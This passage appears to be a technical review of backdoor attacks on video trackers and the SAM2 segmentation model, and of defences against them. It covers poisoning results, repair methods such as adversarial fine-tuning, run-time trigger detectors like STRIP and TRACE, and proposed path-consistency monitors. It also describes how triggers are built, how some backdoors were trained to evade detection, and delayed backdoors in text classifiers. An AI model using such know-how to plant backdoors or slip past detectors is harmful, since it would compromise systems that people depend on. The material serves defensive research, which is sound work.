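SAM2 is a video segmentation model that does much the same job as a tracker. The user marks an object with a point, a box or a full outline, and the model uses its memory of earlier frames to outline that object in every later frame. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, from December 2025, presents BadVSFM, an attack that makes the outline vanish when a trigger appears.

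SAM2 was hard to attack through conventional poisoned training. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned using the BadNets method, the model returned an empty outline for 3.5 per cent of triggered DAVIS frames when the user gave a point, compared with 2.1 per cent for the clean model. It returned no empty outlines when the user gave a box or outline. BadVSFM succeeds because its attacker controls training and fine-tunes the image encoder and the outline decoder separately. The danger is therefore a downloaded model, so the defences that matter are those that work on a finished model.

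The paper tests five defences. Earlier sections cover four of them: fine-tuning, pruning, spectral signatures and STRIP. The fifth, PGBD, uses prototypes to guide how it manipulates a model's internal activations, and the paper adapts it to SAM2. The table shows attack success for each type of prompt. It also shows overlap on ordinary videos for box prompts, where an overlap of 1 is perfect.

| Defence against BadVSFM | Success, point | Success, box | Success, outline | Ordinary overlap, box |
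|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.852 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | 97.4% | 90.8% | 49.3% | 0.860 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% clean data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 0.804 |
| Pruning 5 channels | 91.5% | 92.3% | 46.7% | 0.850 |
| Pruning 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% | 0.843 |
| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.847 |
| Spectral signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 0.866 |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% | 0.876 |

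No defence lowered the attack's success rate by more than six points for any prompt, and several raised it. The user's prompt had a larger effect than any defence. Giving the full outline of the object roughly halved the success rate without any defence, presumably because an outline specifies precisely what to follow. Users who can supply one can therefore reduce the risk with little effort, though they can't eliminate it.

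According to the paper's text, fine-tuning on 10 per cent of the data increased success for all three prompts, but the table shows a fall from 48.3 to 44.1 per cent for outlines. PGBD and the lightest pruning have identical results for point prompts on all three measures, which may be a copying error. Ordinary overlap for point prompts rose from 0.556 to 0.820 with spectral signatures and 0.834 with STRIP, well above the clean model's 0.642. Filtering out suspicious samples shouldn't raise overlap that far, so something else must have changed between the runs. The paper gives no detection rates for either method, which makes it hard to judge them as detectors.

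The pruning test was also light. It removed at most 30 channels from a single convolutional layer, although SAM2 is built mainly from Transformer layers.

Further tests altered the triggered frames, which indicates how well BadVSFM would survive attempts to clean the video. Heavy JPEG compression raised success for outline prompts from 42.7 to 76.1 per cent. Blurring the frame as if the camera had moved lowered success for box prompts from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. Covering three quarters of the trigger lowered it to 66.0 per cent, but a defender could do that reliably only if they knew where the trigger was.

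### Repairs designed for boxes

Most of these defences came from image classification. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that such methods assume a single label per picture, which doesn't hold for object detectors because they output many boxes. Until recently, detectors had almost no repair methods of their own. *BadDet+* (January 2026), an attack paper, tested versions of fine-tuning but excluded adversarial fine-tuning on the grounds that the classification methods couldn't be directly adapted.

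In May 2026, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues published *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, which adapts adversarial fine-tuning to repair backdoored object detectors. They knew of only one earlier repair method for such detectors, which works on one older type of detector and requires poisoned examples. Their method needs a small set of clean images and no knowledge of the trigger.

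In adversarial fine-tuning, the defender computes a small error-causing change for each image and uses it in place of the unknown trigger. A backdoored model has a shortcut from trigger to error, and a search for changes that cause errors tends to find ones that use this shortcut. Fine-tuning the model to answer correctly despite these changes weakens the shortcut. Unlike trigger reverse-engineering, the method doesn't require the defender to find one pattern that works on every image or to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

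Dunnett and colleagues restrict the change to the box of one object. The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor renames objects or hides them, so the search considers both. If τ is the confidence a detector needs to report an object, *s*ₒ the highest score of any wrong class and *s*ₘ the highest score of any class, the two losses are

log(1 + *e*^(τ − *s*ₒ)) for a wrong name, and log(1 + *e*^(*s*ₘ − τ)) for a disappearance.

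The search gives more weight to whichever loss is already lower, on the assumption that the easier failure is probably the one the attacker built in. A further term for the wrong-name loss favours one dominant wrong class over several weak ones.

The repair then trains on both the original and the altered picture. A detector's ordinary loss covers many candidate boxes, most of them background, so the one object that matters can have little influence on it. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a loss that applies only to the candidates matched to that object. This loss pushes the correct class's score above τ and every other class's score below τ. They report a better trade-off between suppressing the attack and detecting the objects than with classification-based repairs, on three detectors, including one Transformer.

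Trackers have the same dilution problem, so this looks like the most promising repair to adapt. Only disappearance is relevant, since a tracker doesn't name objects. It also has no reporting threshold, because the highest-scoring cell wins however low its score. The defender could therefore compare the best score on the object, *s*₁, with the best score elsewhere in the search region, *s*₂. The search would look for a change to the object that lowers *s*₁ − *s*₂, and fine-tuning would add

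log(1 + *e*^(*s*₂ − *s*₁))

to the tracker's ordinary loss. Against FSBA, the change would have to go on the template, and against TAT on both crops. This adaptation is untested. The search changes every pixel slightly, whereas BadTrack's chessboard changes a few pixels a lot, so the two may not use the same shortcut.

Evidence from another model with continuous outputs is mixed. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) attacks a model that predicts where a person will look in a picture and for how long. In its experiments, no defence both removed the backdoor and kept the model useful. Neural attention distillation came closest. When a visual trigger made the model exaggerate viewing times, distillation lowered attack success from 87.1 to 22.4 per cent, but success stayed above 70 per cent for triggers that included text. SecureGaze, which worked well on ordinary gaze models, failed to detect either of the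 paper's attacks, so its repair step never started.

### Who ran the tests

The repair results above for trackers (from Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues) and for SAM2 all come from papers that present attacks. Researchers presenting an attack have little reason to tune a defence until it works, and these researchers mostly chose generic methods and tested each repair on a single model. Researchers who propose repair methods have the opposite incentive, and the successes that Karim and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues report are not on trackers. A limited literature search found no independent tests of repairs on trackers or of defences designed for trackers.

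An independent test should also check whether the backdoor can return after a repair that appears to have worked. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that existing repairs don't fully eliminate backdoors, and considers an attacker who tries to reactivate what remains without access to the training data, the repair procedure or the model's weights. A tracker that passes a test with the original trigger might therefore still fail with a larger or slightly altered one, or after its owner fine-tunes it for a new camera. The tester should repeat the measurement under each of these conditions and compare the results with those from a clean-trained tracker shown the same pattern.

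## Catching the trigger while the tracker is running

Someone who has to use a tracker that may have a backdoor can try to destroy the trigger by altering every frame before the tracker receives it, or try to detect the trigger and raise an alarm. Altering every frame causes no false alarms, because there is nothing to decide about each frame, but it also changes clean video and may make ordinary tracking worse. Detection leaves the video unchanged, but the defender has to choose a threshold and have a fallback for when the alarm goes off.

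### Altering every frame

A backdoor often responds weakly to a pattern that differs slightly from the one in the poisoned data, so altering the video might disable it. Li and colleagues changed the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every test frame before passing it to a SiamFC++ tracker backdoored with FSBA. With the trigger in the first frame, precision on OTB100 stayed below 40 per cent at every strength they tried, up to 0.4, compared with 25.5 per cent without these changes. When they added random noise instead, it stayed below 30 per cent at all five levels, and precision without the trigger fell as the noise increased.

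Huang and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on a SiamRPN++ backdoored with clean-label BadTrack. Stronger noise and larger changes to hue or saturation lowered EAO on both triggered and ordinary videos. Changing brightness or contrast didn't restore tracking either.

These were mild tests for these triggers. Li and colleagues used a black-and-white square, and changes to hue and saturation have no effect on black, white or grey. A brightness or contrast setting of 0.4 reduces the difference between black and white from 255 levels to no less than 153, which leaves the pattern easy to recognise. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 25, about a tenth of the original difference. The results show that these filters fail against high-contrast patterns, but a faint or coloured trigger might be more fragile.

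Defenders of classifiers can also flip, shrink or shift the picture. Li and colleagues rule this out for trackers because it moves the object, but that is stricter than necessary, since a defender who mirrors every frame can mirror the predicted box back. A greater limitation is that the tracker undoes many of these changes. SiamRPN++ crops and rescales each frame around the object, so shifting or shrinking the whole frame barely changes what the network receives. Mirroring, quarter turns and stretching in one direction would survive the cropping, but mirroring a chessboard trigger still leaves a chessboard, at most with its colours swapped. Neither group tested any of these changes.

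### Blending and class probabilities

STRIP, the run-time blending test mentioned earlier, measures how stable the model's predictions are. The defender blends the incoming picture with *N* others and computes the average entropy

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σ_y *p*ₙ(*y*) log *p*ₙ(*y*),

where *p*ₙ(*y*) is the probability that the model gives class *y* for blend *n*. The entropy is high if the blends confuse the model and low if a trigger keeps it on the attacker's class. For ten classes, the entropy is 2.3 if the model is completely unsure and about 0.08 if it gives one class 99 per cent.

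The measure needs a list of classes over which the probabilities can spread, but a tracker only gives each location a confidence that the object is there. If blending hides the object, a clean tracker may label every location as background with high confidence, which is also the effect of BadTrack's trigger. Cheng's adaptation, which checks whether the score map stays the same, suits targeted attacks such as TAT, where the trigger produces a peak that can remain after blending.

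Object detectors do have classes, but STRIP works badly on them too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it for comparison with their own method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*. According to their supplementary material, they blended each picture with 100 noise patterns and averaged the entropy over all detected boxes. In one setting, they flagged pictures whose average fell outside the range 0.3 to 0.7. Averaging can hide a trigger. If nine ordinary boxes have an entropy of 0.5 and the trigger's box has 0, the average is 0.45, well inside the range. An object that the trigger has made invisible to the detector has no box, so it isn't included in the average.

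Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested Detector Cleanse, an earlier method designed for detectors. It blends 100 clean object crops into each predicted box and flags any entropy that differs from the normal value of 0.55 by more than 0.3. They object that its criteria depend on the type of attack, which a defender wouldn't know. They wrote their own version because the original code was not public, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to Detector Cleanse.

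### Changing the background and the foreground

TRACE runs two tests on each picture. The first blends 30 unrelated scenes into the picture, one at a time and at low opacity, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Detectors rely partly on context. In one example, the detector recognised a banana largely by the green plants around it. Confidence in a real object therefore varies with the background, whereas confidence in a false object created by a trigger stays nearly the same. Confidence in stop signs also stays steady because they all look alike, so TRACE compares any object with suspiciously steady confidence to a reference photograph of its class and ignores close matches.

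A trigger that makes objects vanish leaves no detection whose confidence could be measured. The second test therefore pastes small stop signs at random positions, over 50 rounds. In a clean picture the detector recognises the sign almost anywhere. Near a trigger that hides objects, confidence in the sign drops sharply, and it recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Other objects may also reappear at that point. If *V*_b is the lowest variance in the background test and *V*_f the variance in the foreground test, the picture's suspicion score is

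σ(*V*_f) − σ(*V*_b), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

The table gives the average ROC-AUC over seven attacks, this time for telling triggered pictures from clean ones.

| Detector and dataset | TRACE | Detector Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, COCO | 0.824 | 0.635 | 0.533 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.849 | 0.633 | 0.554 |
| YOLO, PASCAL VOC | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.551 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.818 | 0.628 | 0.572 |
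| YOLO, synthetic traffic signs | 0.914 | 0.651 | 0.538 |

Attacks that hide objects are the closest to BadTrack. On YOLO with COCO, TRACE scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.97 against the three that use a patch. It did worse when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, scoring 0.82 on YOLO and 0.75 on Faster R-CNN.

A ROC-AUC of 0.9 is less impressive for video than for single pictures. If the scores of clean and triggered pictures are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of clean pictures would catch about 30 per cent of triggered ones. At 30 frames a second, that threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a minute on clean video. Raising the alarm only after several suspicious frames would help, but less than it might seem, because neighbouring frames tend to cause the same errors.

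Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade TRACE, and concluded that evasion weakens the attack too much. Their figures only partly support this. In the strongest version of an attack that hides objects, attack success dropped to 58 per cent and TRACE's ROC-AUC to 0.59. In a milder version, the ROC-AUC was 0.58, hardly better than guessing, yet the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time, a rate an attacker might well accept.

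Speed is another obstacle. TRACE's 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of stop signs require at least 80 extra runs of the model for each picture. A tracker that normally handles 70 frames a second would need more than a second per frame to do these runs one after another. TRACE also judges each picture separately, so it could miss a trigger spread over several frames.

A version for trackers that needs less computation, so far only an idea, would cover parts of the object instead of adding stop signs. Hiding part of an object normally lowers a tracker's confidence in it, so if hiding one small part raises the confidence sharply, that part may contain a trigger. On the 100-by-60 object used in earlier examples, a grey patch 24 pixels wide, moved in steps of 12, would completely cover BadTrack's 12-pixel pattern in at least one of 32 positions. At 70 runs a second, this takes about half a second.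 That is practical if the defender checks the object's last reliable position, and only when confidence has suddenly dropped. Against FSBA, the defender would cover parts of the template instead, and would need to do so only once, at the start.

### Checking the path

A tracker produces a sequence of boxes that should be consistent with one another, so a defender can compare each box with the others, which isn't possible with a detector that works on single images. The checks below are proposed backdoor defences based on how trackers work. Li and colleagues did not test them on FSBA, nor did Huang and colleagues on BadTrack, so the checks' detection rates against these attacks are unknown.

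The defender can also run the tracker backwards. After some frames, the defender makes a new template from the latest predicted box, tracks back to the first frame, and measures the IoU between the resulting box and the original one. If BadTrack has moved the box from one cyclist to another, the backward run should end on the other cyclist. If the tracker follows only the uncovered half of the object, the IoU may still be about 0.5, so whether the check flags this depends on the threshold. TAT could pass the check because its trigger must also be in the first template, so a backward run that follows the trigger may end very near the original object.

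Running the tracker back through 2,500 frames takes about 36 seconds at 70 frames a second. The defender could instead check every 30 frames against the box from 30 frames earlier, which only doubles the total computation. The check has to cover every interval, because after a jump the tracker may follow the wrong object consistently, and later checks may not reveal the error. This method could also miss a slow drift. If a box 100 pixels wide moves 3 pixels off its object during each interval, the IoU between the correct and the shifted box is still 0.94 after one interval but only 0.54 after ten. To detect this drift, the defender would need to run the tracker back to the first frame occasionally.

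Another option is to run a second tracker and compare the two trackers' boxes. The second tracker should have different training data, or both may have learned the same backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained OSTrack and DiMP on the same four collections, so those two would be a poor pair, whereas SiamRPN++ and DiMP share only COCO. Two trackers with the same untargeted backdoor might still reveal it if their boxes go wrong in different directions, but with a targeted backdoor both would follow the trigger and their boxes would agree.

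Ordinary tracking mistakes would cause many false alarms. On GOT-10k, the clean OSTrack overlapped the object by at least half in 94.6 per cent of frames and the clean SiamRPN++ in 79.4 per cent, so in at least 15 per cent of frames only OSTrack met that standard. The problem is worse in long videos, such as those in LaSOT, where a clean DiMP reached half overlap in only 65.2 per cent of frames. A disagreement also doesn't show which tracker is wrong, although a third tracker could settle some cases.

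An independent object detector removes the need for a second tracker, but it recognises only the classes it was trained on. It can detect that the box contains no person, but not that the box has moved to a different person.

The check that needs the least computation looks for sudden changes in the box's position, its size, or the features of its contents. It needs no second model and could run on every frame. A jump to a lookalike changes the position a lot but the features only a little, so the defender should monitor both. The attack that keeps the box in place causes no sudden change, so the defender would have to notice that the object's surroundings inside the box are changing while the box does not move.

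| Check | What it should reveal | What it may miss | False alarms on clean video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward run | A jump to another object | TAT; slow drift over short intervals | Occlusion; an object that has turned; lookalikes crossing |
| Second tracker | A backdoor in only one of the trackers | A targeted backdoor in both | Either tracker's ordinary failures, especially among lookalikes |
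| Object detector | A box on empty background | A jump to an object of the same class | Blurred, small or partly hidden objects |
| Sudden change | A jump; a box that abruptly grows or shrinks | Slow drift; a box held still | Fast motion; cuts; zooming; occlusion |

Occlusion is probably the hardest of these cases, because a passing lorry and BadTrack's trigger both remove the object's peak from the score map, leaving the highest score somewhere else. The covering test might tell them apart, since hiding a small part of the lorry would not restore the peak.

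### Trackers that keep learning

Huang and colleagues expected online updating to help against BadTrack. They also poisoned the training data of DiMP, and the resulting tracker had an AUC of 49.6 per cent on triggered LaSOT videos, against 54.7 per cent for a clean DiMP. The loss was about 5 points, compared with 50 for OSTrack.

The small loss doesn't show that updating protects the tracker, because DiMP lacks the division into template and search region that BadTrack relies on. The pattern can appear in DiMP's reference frames as well, so the attack no longer trains the association it was designed to train. Running the same backdoored DiMP with updating switched off after the first frame would separate the two explanations. If its AUC on triggered videos fell much further than a clean DiMP's under the same restriction, updating would be part of the reason the loss was small.

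Updating the tracker as it runs could in principle help or harm. If the trigger only lowers the tracker's confidence, the box stays on the object and the tracker can learn that the object now has a pattern on it. If the box jumps at once, the tracker starts learning from the wrong object. It might then fail to return to the right one when the trigger disappears, although ordinary trackers attacked with BadTrack often do return.

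Zhang, Pu and colleagues claim a result for TSBA that counts against treating trackers that use temporal information as safe. This doesn't settle whether online updating helps, because a tracker can use temporal information without updating itself, for example by keeping several earlier templates or taking its past boxes as input. Testing TSBA on DiMP with and without updating would be more informative than testing it on further trackers that differ in several ways at once.

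### When the trigger is gone before the failure shows

Many run-time detectors examine the current input, on the assumption that the model misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "immediacy assumption" and lists STRIP, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse among the defences that rely on it. The paper's backdoor, tested on language models that classify text, stays inactive until the trigger has appeared a set number of times, so a test that looks for an immediate reaction finds none before then.

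Their attacker has to add a counter to the model's structure. An attacker could do the same to a tracker distributed as a complete program. A developer could easily exclude the counter by loading only the weights into a trusted copy of the tracker's code.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. An agent, such as a simulated wrestler or a program that manages a wireless network, learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and its backdoor may respond to a whole sequence of an opponent's movements. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, search for such sequences in a simulator. If *r*ₜ is the agent's reward at step *t*, they look for the opponent's actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T that maximise

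Σₜ γ^(*t* − 1) (−*r*ₜ),

where γ is at most 1 and can give later steps less weight. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a possible next action. It simulates what follows, passes the worst outcome for the agent back up the tree, and spends more of its effort near the actions that did the most harm. Replaying the best candidates confirms whether they reliably make the agent fail. When the agent is in use and an opponent's action comes close to a known trigger, a short search looks for a safer response than the one the agent would have chosen.

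Chen and colleagues report that, in a contest between simulated humanoids, they detected over 99 per cent of backdoors and raised the agent's win rate from 35 to 53 per cent by using safer responses. They acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. The search also needs a simulator and a reward.

For a tracker, annotated videos could supply both. The reward would be the overlap with the true box, and replaying a video is simpler than simulating a contest because the tracker's output doesn't change what the camera has already filmed. The search could then choose the frames in which a suspected pattern appears. Thirty frames allow about a billion combinations, too many to try one by one, so a tree search would help. It would still need a candidate pattern, for example from trigger reverse-engineering, because a tracker's trigger can be any picture, whereas an opponent has a limited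 set of movements. The true box is unknown while the tracker is in use, so this search could only test the tracker beforehand.

An ordinary tracker can fail some time after the trigger appears, even without a counter or a sequence of actions, because FSBA's first-frame trigger stays in the template after it has gone from the video. Suppose the box leaves the object in frame 200 and a monitor keeps only the latest 30 frames. None of these frames contains the trigger, so blending or covering them will not reveal it. If the box has settled on another object, its recent path may also look smooth.

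The monitor should therefore keep the first frame and the template for as long as the tracker runs. It could also make a second template from the same position in the next frame, since most objects hardly move in a thirtieth of a second. If tracking with the two templates soon gives different results, one of them may be corrupt. A fast-moving object would cause false alarms, and the comparison would fail if the trigger stayed for several frames. In some FSBA tests, the trigger stayed for the first tenth of the video, which could be 250 frames of a 2,500-frame video. The defender would then also need templates from later frames.

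Tests of a monitor with a short memory should include videos with the trigger in the first frame only, and should report separately any failures that begin after that frame has left the memory. The same videos should also be run on a clean-trained tracker, and videos without the trigger on the backdoored one, to find out how many alarms come from the backdoor rather than from ordinary tracking errors.
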